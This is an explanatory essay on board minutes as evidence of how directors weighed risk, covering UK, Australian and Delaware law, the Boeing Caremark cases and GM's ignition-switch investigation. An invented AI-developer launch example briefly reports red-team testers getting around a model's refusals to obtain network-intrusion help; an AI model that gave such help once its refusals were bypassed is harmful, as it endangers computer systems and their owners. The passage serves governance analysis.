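# Board Minutes as Evidence of How Risks Were Weighed, and What They Could Tell Inspectors of AI Developers

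## What board minutes record and who reads them

Board minutes are the official written record of a meeting of a company's board of directors or one of its committees. They list who attended, what the directors received and what they decided, and they usually give some account of the discussion. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the company's largest decisions and is legally responsible for how the company is run. So when a product kills someone or a bank fails, people who want to know how the directors weighed the risk beforehand tend to ask for the minutes. A government inspector trying to understand why an AI developer released a particular model would probably ask for them too.

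Readers of board minutes get a summary written by the company's own staff or lawyers and approved by the directors, whose conduct may be in question.

### From agenda to signed minutes

The chair and the company secretary, who looks after the board's procedures and records, settle an agenda. Managers write the board papers, the reports and presentations directors receive for the meeting. The secretary, an assistant or sometimes a lawyer takes notes during the meeting and then drafts the minutes. Experienced minute-takers told ICSA, the UK's professional body for company secretaries, that drafting often takes two or three times as long as the meeting (*Minute taking*, 2017). The secretary usually agrees the draft with the chair, may send technical passages to the executives concerned, and then circulates it to everyone who attended. The board approves the text, ideally at its next meeting,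 and the chair signs it. The formal record consists of the minutes, board papers, resolutions (the board's formal decisions) and signed approvals.

Each of these steps gives somebody a chance to change the text. ICSA defends editing because the directors are responsible for accuracy, but one person it consulted complained that directors sometimes add or remove material to make themselves look better. For transactions, lawyers sometimes draft the minutes before the meeting. The law firm Freshfields warns in *Board minutes* that courts give such drafts less weight, and even less to standard wording repeated across sets of minutes. Late approval raises similar doubts. In *Minutes Are Worth the Minutes* (2024), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, describes a committee that approved the minutes of ten meetings in one sitting, after the lawsuit about its conduct had begun.

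Swabey's *Board meeting minutes top writing tips* advises secretaries to destroy their meeting notes once the board has approved the minutes, because old notes can create a second version of events. Swabey is policy director of the institute that used to be ICSA, so this is mainstream advice in Britain. American practice varies more. Jackson and Dockery, of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describe a range from keeping every note to destroying everything except the final text. In *Minutes of directors' meetings*, the Australian barristers Hogan-Doran and Gration (2025) consider routine destruction lawful until a lawsuit is under way or likely, when it can become a crime. They also cite a case in which the judge reconstructed a meeting from the secretary's detailed handwritten notes, evidence that a company may lose if it destroys them. Transcription software makes the problem of conflicting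 records worse, since a court would probably admit a stored transcript, and the transcript may contradict the minutes.

### Legal standing

In the UK, section 248 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires every company to minute all proceedings at directors' meetings and to keep the minutes for at least ten years. Officers who fail to comply commit an offence. Under section 249, minutes authenticated by the chair are evidence of what happened, and the law presumes that the recorded proceedings duly took place until someone proves otherwise. Neither section specifies how much detail the minutes must contain.

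Section 251A of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* gives companies one month to enter meeting proceedings and resolutions in a minute book, and a "reasonable time" to have the minutes signed. A signed minute is then evidence "unless the contrary is proved". Lawyers disagree about how those words affect the burden of proof. Hogan-Doran and Gration read them as requiring the company and its directors to show that the minutes are wrong. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, in *The Art And Science Of Company Minutes* (2026), cites court rulings that the burden does not shift and that judges must weigh the minutes against all the other evidence. Corrs's reading seems stronger, since an appeal court has endorsed it.

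In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the only rule about keeping minutes is that an officer must record the directors' proceedings in a book. A more consequential rule, Section 220 of the state's *General Corporation Law*, lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect the minutes and the materials that directors received in connection with the board's actions. In March 2025, legislators narrowed the section to a list of formal documents, which does not include informal email (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, 2025). If a company has no minutes, however, a court may order it to hand over their "functional equivalent", which could well mean emails. A company with orderly minutes can therefore usually keep its directors' emails from shareholders who have not yet sued.

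### The readers

Directors read the minutes first, to check what they agreed and who has to do what by when. A new director may read old minutes to learn why the company does things as it does. If someone sues them, directors look to the minutes for proof that they took care. Managers read minutes for their instructions. Auditors read them to find decisions and disputes that the accounts should reflect.

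Outsiders read minutes with more suspicion. A shareholder inspecting them under Section 220 is often deciding whether to sue. Securities regulators can compare minutes with what a company told investors. In 1992 the US regulator found that Caterpillar had broken disclosure rules because its public reports left out a risk from a foreign subsidiary that was highlighted in its board minutes. Judges want to see which considerations mattered to the board and which documents it relied on, according to Strine. In Delaware, if the minutes don't mention a serious risk, judges may take that as a sign that nobody was monitoring it. Supervisors, the official bodies that continuously oversee regulated firms, look for challenge, meaning questions from directors that test what management proposes or reports. According to a National Law Review article for bank boards, supervisors treat a discussion missing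 from the minutes as one that never took place.

No single set of minutes suits every reader, because the detail that reassures a supervisor can also help a hostile lawyer. ICSA found that minutes at British financial firms had become more detailed under regulatory pressure, while American companies kept theirs very brief because they feared having to hand them to an opponent in court.

### Privilege and waiver

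Some of what directors hear never reaches these outside readers because it is privileged. Privilege is the legal right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers made to obtain legal advice or prepare for litigation. Waiver is the loss of that right, usually because the client showed the material to an outsider.

The law firm Kennedys stresses in *Board minutes under the microscope* that a lawyer's presence does not make the minutes privileged. Privilege covers the advice and any passage that reveals it. A decision the board takes after hearing the advice stays open to inspection. In an example from a London solicitor's note, printed by ICSA, a board consults its lawyers and then agrees to buy a company. The discussion of the advice is privileged, but the decision to buy is not.

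A company can waive legal privilege with a single sentence. In an Australian case that Hogan-Doran and Gration recount, a company gave its opponent a board paper saying that, on its lawyers' advice, the risk of damages was low. The judge held that by disclosing this conclusion the company had lost privilege over the whole advice. To avoid this, boards often record in the minutes only that the directors received legal advice on a subject, or put the advice in a separate annex that the company can remove before showing the minutes to anyone else.

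### The case for short minutes

Many lawyers advise boards to write little. *Memorializing Board and Committee Meetings*, Joel Trotter's memorandum for the law firm Latham & Watkins, argues that minutes should record what the board did and mostly leave out what people said. Detail can hurt a company in two ways. An opponent can misrepresent what the secretary wrote, and anything missing from an otherwise full account looks like something the directors never considered.

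Murphy and Arora's *Board papers and board minutes* cites an Australian ruling that where a company habitually keeps detailed minutes, the absence of a significant event from them can suggest that the event did not happen. The inference is weaker against a company whose minutes are always brief. In another Australian case, the minutes did not record discussion in detail, and the judge declined to infer that the directors had failed to discuss the matter.

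Hindsight can also make a doubt that was resolved look like a warning that the board ignored. If a director asks whether a product is ready and gets a satisfactory answer, but the minutes quote the doubt, a lawyer can read it out in court after the product has failed. Directors also argue for positions they don't hold, to test a proposal. The Australian Institute of Company Directors and Governance Institute of Australia's *Joint statement on board minutes* (2019) treats this as part of a healthy discussion and warns that recording it could stop it. One person whom ICSA consulted thought that directors who expect to be named in the minutes may hesitate to ask an expert to explain a report in simple terms. A board whose directors are too embarrassed to ask basic questions will weigh risks badly, even if it keeps good minutes.

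The claim about candour rests on what practitioners say, and none of this guidance measures it. It is mainly an argument against recording names and quotations, and gives much less reason to leave out the grounds for a decision. The advisers disagree about whether to record those grounds. For a major decision, Trotter would list broad topics and show that discussion took place, but leave out its content, because this makes "a more protective record". Strine agrees that it is unwise to attribute statements to particular directors, but he wants the minutes to record the material considerations, because judges tend to doubt directors who later swear that they considered something the minutes omit. ICSA and the two Australian institutes also want minutes to include reasons.

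Defensive minute-taking means writing minutes mainly to limit later legal or regulatory exposure. The Australian institutes warn against it, while Kennedys tells boards to treat minutes as "litigation exhibits". The practice can make minutes longer as well as shorter, because a board that fears its supervisor more than its shareholders may include many assurances that its members debated vigorously.

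### One launch, minuted three ways

Suppose the board of an AI developer meets on 12 March to consider a new model. In a paper to the board, management proposes releasing it to all customers on 19 March. According to an annex, the model gave usable help with breaking into computer networks in 6 of 200 attempts once testers had got around its refusals, against 1 in 200 for the previous model. An outside testing firm has asked for three more weeks. The head of safety tells the board that a new filter should catch most such requests, though nobody has tried it at full scale. After an hour, the board decides to release the model to business customers only. One director, Ms Adeyemi, votes against.

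The secretary could minute only the bare decision:

> The board received a paper on the release of the model. It resolved, by a majority, to approve a release to business customers on 19 March.

Or the secretary could reach for stock phrases:

> The board received a paper on the release of the model. There was a robust discussion, with considerable challenge to management on safety, timing and commercial matters. Having weighed all relevant factors, the board resolved to approve a release to business customers on 19 March. Ms Adeyemi asked that her dissent be recorded.

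Or the minutes could give specific reasons:

> Management proposed releasing the model to all customers on 19 March. The board noted the network-intrusion results in the annex (6 of 200 attempts, compared with 1 of 200 for the previous model) and the outside testers' request for three more weeks. The head of safety advised that the new filter should stop most network-intrusion requests but had not been tried at full scale. The board considered waiting for the testers or releasing to business customers only. It preferred the limited release because the company knows who its business customers are and can withdraw their access. It resolved to release to business customers on 19 March and to decide on general release in April, when the head of safety would present the testers' report. Ms Adeyemi voted against because she wanted a full-scale trial of the filter first.

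Five questions bring out the differences.

| Question | Bare decision | Stock phrases | Specific reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the directors know? | They had a paper | They had a paper and discussed three broad topics | The test results, the testers' request and the doubt about the filter |
| What alternatives did they consider? | No information | No information | Waiting, or a limited release, with the reason for their choice |
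| Who objected, and why? | At least one director, unnamed | Ms Adeyemi, for unknown reasons | Ms Adeyemi, because the filter was untried at full scale |
| What changed as a result? | No information | No information | A narrower release and a second decision in April |
| Who really decided, and when? | The board, 12 March | The board, 12 March | The board, 12 March |

The stock version is more than twice as long as the bare one, but the only substance it adds is a name. Its wording follows an ICSA specimen that leaves blanks for the particular points on which directors challenged management. Here the secretary has filled those blanks with headings that would suit almost any meeting, so nobody could check the result. The specific version commits the company to facts that an inspector can test, such as whether the annex contains those figures and whether the head of safety brought the testers'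 report in April.

Board papers supply some of what thin minutes leave out. If the minutes record only the decision, an inspector who also obtains management's paper will see that management asked for a release to everyone and the board approved a more limited one. The annex also contains the test results, but its presence in the pack does not prove that any director read it.

The last row of the table is the same in every column, which is misleading here. On 3 March the chief executive had promised the company's largest business customer access to the model on 19 March, and he did not tell the board. The directors believed they were choosing between waiting and a limited release, but he had already committed the company to a date, and their careful compromise happened to keep his promise. An honest secretary could not have minuted any of this, because nobody said it in the meeting. Real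 boards have a milder version of the same problem. At seminars held by the UK's financial regulator in 2010, firms said that challenge often takes place outside formal board discussions. To find the promise, an inspector would need the chief executive's emails or a member of the sales staff willing to talk.

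## Boeing and the Delaware courts: when silent minutes count against directors

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Because Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, its shareholders could use Section 220 to demand the board's records. They used those records to sue the directors, and the judge let the case go ahead largely because of what the records left out. Boeing's board later kept far fuller records of its work on safety. Those records were examined in a second lawsuit after a panel blew out of another 737 in January 2024.

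### What an oversight claim has to show

An oversight claim is a Delaware shareholder suit alleging that directors made no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk. Lawyers also call it a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case. The shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company.

Directors can be liable if they never set up a system for reporting the risk to the board, or if they had a system and knowingly ignored the information it produced. Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough, and most of these claims fail early.

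In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), board minutes helped shareholders keep such a claim from being dismissed. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The shareholders obtained the board's minutes and found no committee responsible for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no sign that managers had told the board about alarming test results. Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations in general. Delaware's Supreme Court found this insufficient. Because Blue Bell made only ice cream, its business depended on that ice cream being safe to eat, so the board itself had to make a good-faith effort to monitor food safety. The minutes supported an inference that it had made none. Chief Justice Strine, who later wrote the essay on minutes, wrote the court's opinion.

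### The first Boeing case

Boeing gave its shareholders more than 44,000 documents, about 630,000 pages in all. Their complaint relied heavily on what they could not find in them. They alleged that before the crashes, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The risks the audit committee handled were mainly financial. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and no procedure required managers to report on it. Directors heard about the 737 MAX mostly in connection with production and sales. Some employees had raised safety concerns with managers, but nothing in the documents showed that these concerns had reached the board.

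The board's records from after the first crash did not help the directors either. The chief executive first held a call with the directors about the crash nearly four weeks later, and he made attendance optional. In February 2019 the board considered an internal investigation and put it off. The second aircraft crashed the following month. A senior director later told reporters that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the aircraft, but the shareholders found no such meeting in the records.

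In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, refused to dismiss the claim against Boeing's directors. She thought the court could fairly assume that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist". *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021), by the law firm Weil, quotes this passage and says the case depended on what the board did not do, "or at least did not document doing". The documents alone could not show whether the board had failed to act or had only failed to record it. Still, the inference was stronger than it would be against a company that had produced few documents, because Boeing produced 630,000 pages and had every reason to include anything that made its directors look attentive.

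The two sides settled in November 2021, two months after the ruling. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a later opinion by the same judge, describes the terms. The company was to receive $237.5 million, and the agreed reforms included a board committee on aerospace safety, extensive reporting to that committee, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate people as chief executive and chair. Because the case never went to trial, no court established what the directors had said to each other about safety before the crashes.

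### From a missing paragraph to a settlement

Shareholders who want to investigate wrongdoing begin by requesting the company's records. They need only a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing, which Delaware's Supreme Court calls the lowest burden of proof in the state's law.

Next they write a complaint, which must contain specific facts and explain why the shareholders did not ask the board to bring the lawsuit. The usual explanation is that too many of the directors face a serious risk of liability to judge the matter fairly. At this stage the shareholders cannot question anyone under oath or make general demands for the company's files, so the board's records are nearly all they have. This limit held in the second Boeing case even though the parties to a parallel federal lawsuit had already exchanged documents on similar issues. In June 2025 Zurn barred the Delaware shareholders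 from obtaining and using those documents, as Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility* recounts.

When the directors then ask the judge to dismiss the case, the judge has to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. If the board kept minutes of every meeting for three years and none mentions the company's most dangerous risk, the judge can reasonably infer that the board did not discuss it.

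If the judge refuses to dismiss the case, the shareholders get discovery, the right to obtain emails, drafts and sworn testimony. Discovery is expensive and embarrassing, and it tends to turn up contradictions. According to Strine, a case that gets this far typically has a settlement value of at least a million dollars, even though the shareholders haven't proved anything yet.

When a judge draws an inference against directors on a motion to dismiss, the judge has decided only that the shareholders' version is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is true. The Walt Disney case shows that a gap in the minutes can be a good reason to investigate but poor evidence of what the investigation will find. Shareholders sued Disney's directors over a lucrative employment contract for an executive, Michael Ovitz. In 2003 the judge let the case proceed, partly because the minutes did not show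 the board discussing the contract's important terms. After four years of discovery and a long trial, the directors won.

### Strine's case for fuller minutes

Strine argues that directors should write more down, and do it quickly. He lists companies that broke the law or badly hurt people but whose directors escaped liability because the records showed them trying to deal with the problem. One is General Motors, which sold cars with dangerous ignition switches. Another is ProAssurance, a liability insurer that had set aside too little money for claims. Its minutes and presentations showed the board consulting auditors and actuaries and following the trend in claims, and the shareholders dropped their argument that the board had failed to monitor the risk.

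Sparse minutes also weaken directors' testimony. If a director testifies to a worry that the minutes omit, the opposing lawyer will ask why it is missing and why the director voted to approve the minutes.

Minutes written late have a different weakness, because their authors may already know the outcome. In litigation over the sale of Columbia Pipeline, the judge gave less weight to minutes that the company had prepared after it knew the outcome of the sale. In *FrontFour v. Taube*, the company finalised its minutes after the plaintiff had sued, so the judge gave them no presumptive weight and used them only as a summary of the defendants' arguments. In a third case, the judge complained about minutes written a year after the meeting by someone who had not been there. Approving months of minutes at once causes a similar problem, because the directors have probably forgotten much of what happened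 and may not read closely.

This conflicts less than it first appears with Trotter's case for short minutes. Strine accepts short minutes if they record who attended, how long the meeting took, what the board decided and, briefly, what it considered. He also sees a danger in long minutes. If a company pastes in a two-and-a-half-page section on tax, drafted in advance, but gives an hour's debate about a merger one short paragraph, directors who later tell the truth about how they spent the time will look as if they are lying.

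Whether minutes should record the substance of a discussion or only its topics is still disputed. For oversight claims, Strine has the better argument, because shareholders have to show something close to a complete failure to try, and specific evidence that directors worked on the risk makes that very hard. Trotter's worry about stray remarks probably has more force in disputes over a single transaction, where opposing lawyers search every sentence for a contradiction.

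Strine's evidence, however, comes from cases that reached a judge, which he admits are a biased sample. Boards that keep careful minutes may also be more careful about risk, so the cases cannot show how much of the protection came from the minutes. Strine is also not a neutral observer, since he wrote two of the leading opinions on the subject and now works with a law firm that advises boards.

### The second Boeing case

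On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737 had just reached 15,000 feet when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed them to open the panel and repair some rivets, and had never put the bolts back. Nobody inspected the work afterwards or recorded that the bolts had been removed.

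Shareholders sued again before the same judge, but this time Boeing had plenty of records. As Zurn describes it, the board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Directors received reports on inexperienced workers, defective parts from suppliers, tools and debris left inside aircraft, retaliation against staff who raised concerns, and poor record-keeping. The shareholders could no longer argue that the minutes left out safety, so they argued that the board had ignored dozens of warnings, which they listed over 95 pages of their complaint.

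Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She worried that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty, penalizing boards for doing what the law requires. Some of the warnings concerned ordinary business risks, such as a tight labour market. Others, such as those about debris, had no demonstrated connection to the missing bolts. Where the reports described a relevant problem, they also described what management was doing about it.

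Boeing workers "stamp" a manufacturing step to certify that it is complete and correct. Reports to the directors in 2022 and 2023 listed incorrect stamping as a compliance risk. According to the 2023 report, the rate of incorrect stamping had stayed steady since 2021, and two years of training and new tools had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn saw an ongoing risk that managers were working on, and nothing that required the board to step in. This reasoning is persuasive on the legal question of whether the directors acted in bad faith. But an inspector asking whether the board weighed the risk well would want to know what the directors did when they learned that the remedy wasn't working.

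The reports were vaguer about removal records, which workers should have created when they took out the bolts. Directors learned from the reports that the Federal Aviation Administration had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders argued that some of these concerned removal records, but this part of their claim failed because they could not show that the board knew the exact subject. A report that named the subject would have been more useful to the directors, but it would also have strengthened the case against them, which gives whoever writes the board papers an uncomfortable incentive to be vague.

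Even extensive board records can leave it unclear who made a decision. The shareholders also attacked Boeing's production targets as unsafe. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, a summary for the law firm Skadden, that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety. But the December 2022 presentation that Zurn relies on attributes the delay to management, so the directors may have pressed for it or may only have heard about it.

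People with access to the factory uncovered the details of the blowout. The safety board's investigators traced the missing bolts, and the Federal Aviation Administration, after an audit, alleged 97 instances of noncompliance at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Board papers could not have shown the cause, because the workers had left no record for anyone to pass up to the board.

### Emails and the narrower Section 220

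For some years, shareholders who found the formal record too thin could seek emails and other informal documents. In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), an investor in the data company Palantir wanted to know why it had changed an agreement that gave investors rights to information. Palantir argued that Section 220 did not cover emails, and admitted only on appeal that it had no minutes dealing with the decision. Delaware's Supreme Court gave the investor access to emails, holding that a company that does its formal business by email "cannot use its own choice of medium to keep shareholders in the dark". Judges could also order emails where minutes existed but were inadequate. In a case involving Yahoo, a judge found a committee's record for a crucial month "decidedly sparse" and required the company to produce informal documents.

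The amendment of March 2025 made this harder. Many of the categories of formal documents it lists go back only three years. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want with "reasonable particularity", and the company may redact anything not specifically related to that purpose. Any later complaint automatically incorporates everything the company produced, so if shareholders quote one alarming line from a report, the court can also consider the rest of it.

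There are two exceptions. For companies without sufficient formal records, the "functional equivalent" provision keeps much of the Palantir rule. A court can also order other specific records if the shareholder shows a "compelling need" and proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that the records are necessary and essential. Previously, a shareholder only had to show that the documents were probably needed. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article on the amendment, nobody yet knows how much difference judges will see between a need and a compelling need.

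The list's wording may also cause trouble for oversight claims, which are usually about inaction. A company might argue that a warning the board received but did not act on was not connected with any board action, and so falls outside the list.

In February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the 2025 legislation's new protections for transactions in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest, and allowed them to apply to some past transactions (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026). The court did not rule on the legislation's changes to Section 220.

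Two other decisions from 2025 address who may inspect records. In a case about Amazon, the Supreme Court held that lawsuits and investigations by others can give shareholders a credible basis for suspicion before the accusations are resolved, provided the cases have advanced beyond untested allegations. In a case about Paramount, a lower court accepted news reports based on anonymous sources. Both disputes began before the amendment, so the decisions don't show how judges will apply its exceptions. They suggest that shareholders will still qualify for an inspection fairly easily, even if they get less from it.

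Limiting inspection to formal records gives companies a reason to keep minutes, because a board that keeps none risks having to hand over its emails. The Harvard article therefore advises companies to write detailed minutes promptly and attach the main board papers. *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), published by another law firm, Debevoise, after the second Boeing ruling, similarly recommends that boards record their active engagement with reported risks as it happens. A board that follows this advice honestly will leave a much better record of its work than Blue Bell's did.

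The rules do much less to make minutes accurate. Shareholders can check minutes mainly against other formal documents, which the same company's staff wrote, often with advice from the same lawyers. To get anything else, shareholders must prove that they need specific emails, which is hard when they have never seen them. Palantir was easy to catch because it had no minutes of the decision at all, and a company with tidy but misleading minutes is harder to catch.

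In a 2022 case about SharpSpring, which had agreed to be sold, the minutes did not match what the company had told shareholders about the sale process, and the court gave a shareholder access to drafts of the minutes and managers' documents. Lawyers now advise companies to keep minutes consistent with public statements. That is sensible if both are true, but it also removes one of the few signs an outsider could use to tell that something was wrong.

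The first Boeing complaint drew on emails between the chief executive and the directors. Under the amended section, the shareholders would probably have received fewer of those emails, but they could still have argued from the minutes' silence, which the amendment would not have changed. The amendment hurts shareholders most when the minutes are fuller but omit something important. In the invented AI launch described earlier, the minutes with specific reasons would satisfy Section 220, and a shareholder who inspected them would find a careful board and no mention of the chief executive's promise to his largest customer.

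## General Motors: safety meetings without notes

Strine counts General Motors among the companies whose records protected their directors, but people lower down in the company who met to discuss a deadly defect often kept no record.

In 2002 a GM engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved an ignition switch that took far less force to turn than GM's own specification required. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the key from "run" to "accessory". The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM put the switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars. Its engineers knew from the start that the cars stalled, but they treated this as an inconvenience to customers. Those who studied the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that turning the key disabled the airbags. In 2006 DeGiorgio authorised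 a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so later investigators could not see why newer cars had such different accident data. GM began its recall only in February 2014, and eventually recalled about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States. The company counted 13 deaths at first. By the summer of 2015 more than 100 deaths had been attributed to the switch, according to Jennings and Trautman in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*.

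In March 2014 GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas was chairman of Jenner & Block, which Insurance Journal (2014) described as GM's outside counsel. He presented his report to the board in June and summarised it for the Senate the following month in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014).

### Notes and committees

A number of employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes the passage. The investigators found no order banning notes, so they established that employees held this belief and acted on it, but not that any lawyer had told them not to take notes. A lawyer could have given the instruction orally, and it may not have left a written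 record in a company where people avoided writing things down.

Employees could have formed this belief without being instructed, though. In 1973 a junior GM engineer, Edward Ivey, wrote a memo that put the cost of a death at $200,000 and calculated that fatal fuel fires cost the company $2.40 per car. A company lawyer who found the memo in 1981 noted that Ivey's documents were among the most damaging GM could have to hand over. The memo and his comment both came out in lawsuits, and in 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, a sum the judge later reduced. Jennings and Trautman tell this story as part of GM's safety history. Nobody has shown that the people in the ignition-switch meetings had Ivey in mind, but an engineer who remembered the case would have had a reason not to take notes.

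Fear of losing one's job could have a similar effect. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016) transcribes a June 2014 hearing at which the chairman read out a passage from the Valukas report about an employee named Oakley. Oakley was reluctant to push hard on safety issues because he thought his predecessor had lost the job for doing so.

The committees left little more of a record than the individuals did. Valukas wrote that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees", but he could not identify anyone who had made a decision (NAFUSA, *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014). In another passage, which the World Socialist Web Site (2014) reprints, he wrote that the committees rarely kept minutes and that it was often hard to tell who sat on them or what they had considered. Even the barest of the three minutes imagined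 earlier for an AI launch would have been an improvement, because it names the body that decided and the date.

Better minutes would not have solved everything. Mary Barra, who became GM's chief executive in January 2014, described to Valukas what people called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and then leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Careful minutes would have recorded only the agreement. To expose the nod, someone would have had to ask at the next meeting who had done what.

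### Words to avoid

GM did give some of its engineers written instructions on how to write. Engineers who worked on car interiors received them in the slides for a January 2008 training session. The slides are Exhibit B to the May 2014 *Consent Order* between GM and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In that settlement, GM admitted that it had missed the legal deadline for reporting the switch defect and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum penalty.

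Much of the session dealt frankly with the causes of past recalls, such as late design changes and a failure to follow up known issues. Twelve slides near the end cover documentation. In them, GM told engineers to stick to facts, to imagine their words in a major newspaper, and to remember that a reader could take a casual email about a safety risk out of context. One slide lists "judgment words" to avoid. Engineers could easily do without some of them, such as "Kevorkianesque", "rolling sarcophagus" and "you're toast", but the list also includes "bad", "dangerous", "defect", "failure", "problem", "safety" and "serious". The next slide offers "issue, condition, matter" in place of "problem", "has potential safety implications" in place of "safety", and "does not perform to design" in place of "defect".

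This advice has some merit. GM had reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from employees who drove company cars, and judged that 34% contained opinions or other inappropriate language. One driver wrote "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen". Another reported that the windscreen wipers repeatedly ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes. The second comment is much more useful to an engineer. In the slides, GM also told staff to make sure that someone dealt with any product risk they identified.

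Under American law, a manufacturer has five working days to tell NHTSA once it decides that a vehicle has a defect related to safety. GM was teaching engineers to avoid two words on the list, "defect" and "safety", that define this duty. The substitutes don't change the duty, but they make it easier for a busy manager to read a report without noticing that the duty might apply.

An email from October 2005 shows the kind of warning GM stood to lose. An employee was driving a new Chevrolet Impala home when she hit a pothole at 45 miles an hour and the engine shut off. She wrote that this was "a serious safety problem" and that she was "thinking big recall". GM recalled the car in June 2014, two days before a congressman read her email aloud at the House hearing. The words "serious", "safety" and "problem" are all on the 2008 list. But her use of them made no difference for nearly nine years,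 so timid language cannot be the whole explanation for GM's delay. The 2008 session also came too late to explain why engineers misjudged the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005. It was held for one group of engineers, so it is weak evidence of what everyone else at GM learned.

Paragraph 20 of the consent order requires GM's training to "expressly disavow statements diluting the safety message" of the kind found in those twelve slides. Most of GM's duties under the order lasted three years, but paragraph 32 keeps this one in force after that. Also still in force are the duties to maintain a system for employees to report safety concerns without retaliation, and not to delay recall meetings because GM has yet to find a cause or a remedy.

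The order required GM to give NHTSA a written list, every month for a year, of every safety issue its investigators were considering in vehicles already on the road. It did not require safety committees to keep minutes. The lists were probably more useful to a regulator than minutes, because NHTSA could compare one month's list with the next to see how long an issue had stayed open, even if nobody had written down what was said about it.

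### Reconstructing eleven years

Without meeting notes, Valukas had to rely on interviews and other records. In about 70 days, his firm held about 350 interviews with more than 230 people and collected more than 41 million documents. A few interviews lasted six to eight hours. Investigators copied hard drives, including those of top executives, and searched emails, shared drives, databases and hundreds of boxes of paper. They checked each person's account against the documents and other witnesses' accounts. This mattered particularly with DeGiorgio, who had told GM's safety engineers that he never changed the switch. Jennings and Trautman note that emails contradict him.

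The decisive evidence, however, came from the switch itself. In 2013 an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took two switches apart and compared them, which GM's own investigators had not done in years of trying to explain why airbags failed. Even then, GM took another ten months to order a recall.

Interviews are a poor substitute for notes when the key witness says he has forgotten. Fortune (2014) reports that DeGiorgio said, both in interviews and under oath, that he did not remember authorising the change or deciding to keep the part number. House committee members complained that the report did not fully explain why GM had approved a switch that failed its own specification, or why the company did not treat stalling as a safety issue. Valukas had also written to the main lawyers for the victims' families, but none of them replied. The Senate Commerce Committee's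 *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015) quotes a senator as saying that, according to the report, Delphi, which made the switch, had relevant documents that it did not supply.

Valukas told the House committee he had found no evidence that anyone had deliberately withheld what they knew to be safety information about the Cobalt. His team searched a large number of emails, which makes that finding more credible. But if a few people had chosen to conceal the issue at a meeting without notes, and later said they couldn't remember it, the evidence would look much the same as it would after an honest mistake.

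Even the date of the recall decision is open to some doubt. A GM committee decided on 31 January 2014, and the company told NHTSA on 7 February, just within the deadline of five working days. But in November 2014 Insurance Journal reported on emails that the Valukas report does not mention. In one, dated 19 December 2013, a contract employee at GM wrote that the company needed at least 500,000 replacement switches and wanted shipments "ASAP". GM may have been preparing for a decision it had not yet made. Still, if the deadline runs from the committee's decision, a company can order parts six weeks before the committee decides and still notify NHTSA on time.

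Outsiders cannot check the interviews. Jenner & Block's lawyers took notes, but a judge allowed GM to withhold them as privileged, as Steptoe's *Judge Furman Allows GM to Withhold Jenner & Block Interview Notes* explains.

### Too hard on the lawyers, too easy on the company

Valukas blamed GM's in-house lawyers for not spotting a pattern in the claims they were settling and not taking their concerns to more senior lawyers. Evan Slavitt, general counsel of another company, thought much of this unfair. In ACC Docket's *A Failure to Start*, he argues that a trend is easy to see once you know which part was faulty. In his invented example, claims about the ignition switch go 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10, 12 over seven years while claims about four other components also drift upwards, and few lawyers would pick out the switch. To show that GM's lawyers should have spotted the pattern, Valukas needed to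 estimate how many claims GM would normally expect and how much that number varied by chance, but Slavitt found no such analysis in the report. Claims can also rise without any change in the number of accidents, because lawyers who hear of one successful case look for others.

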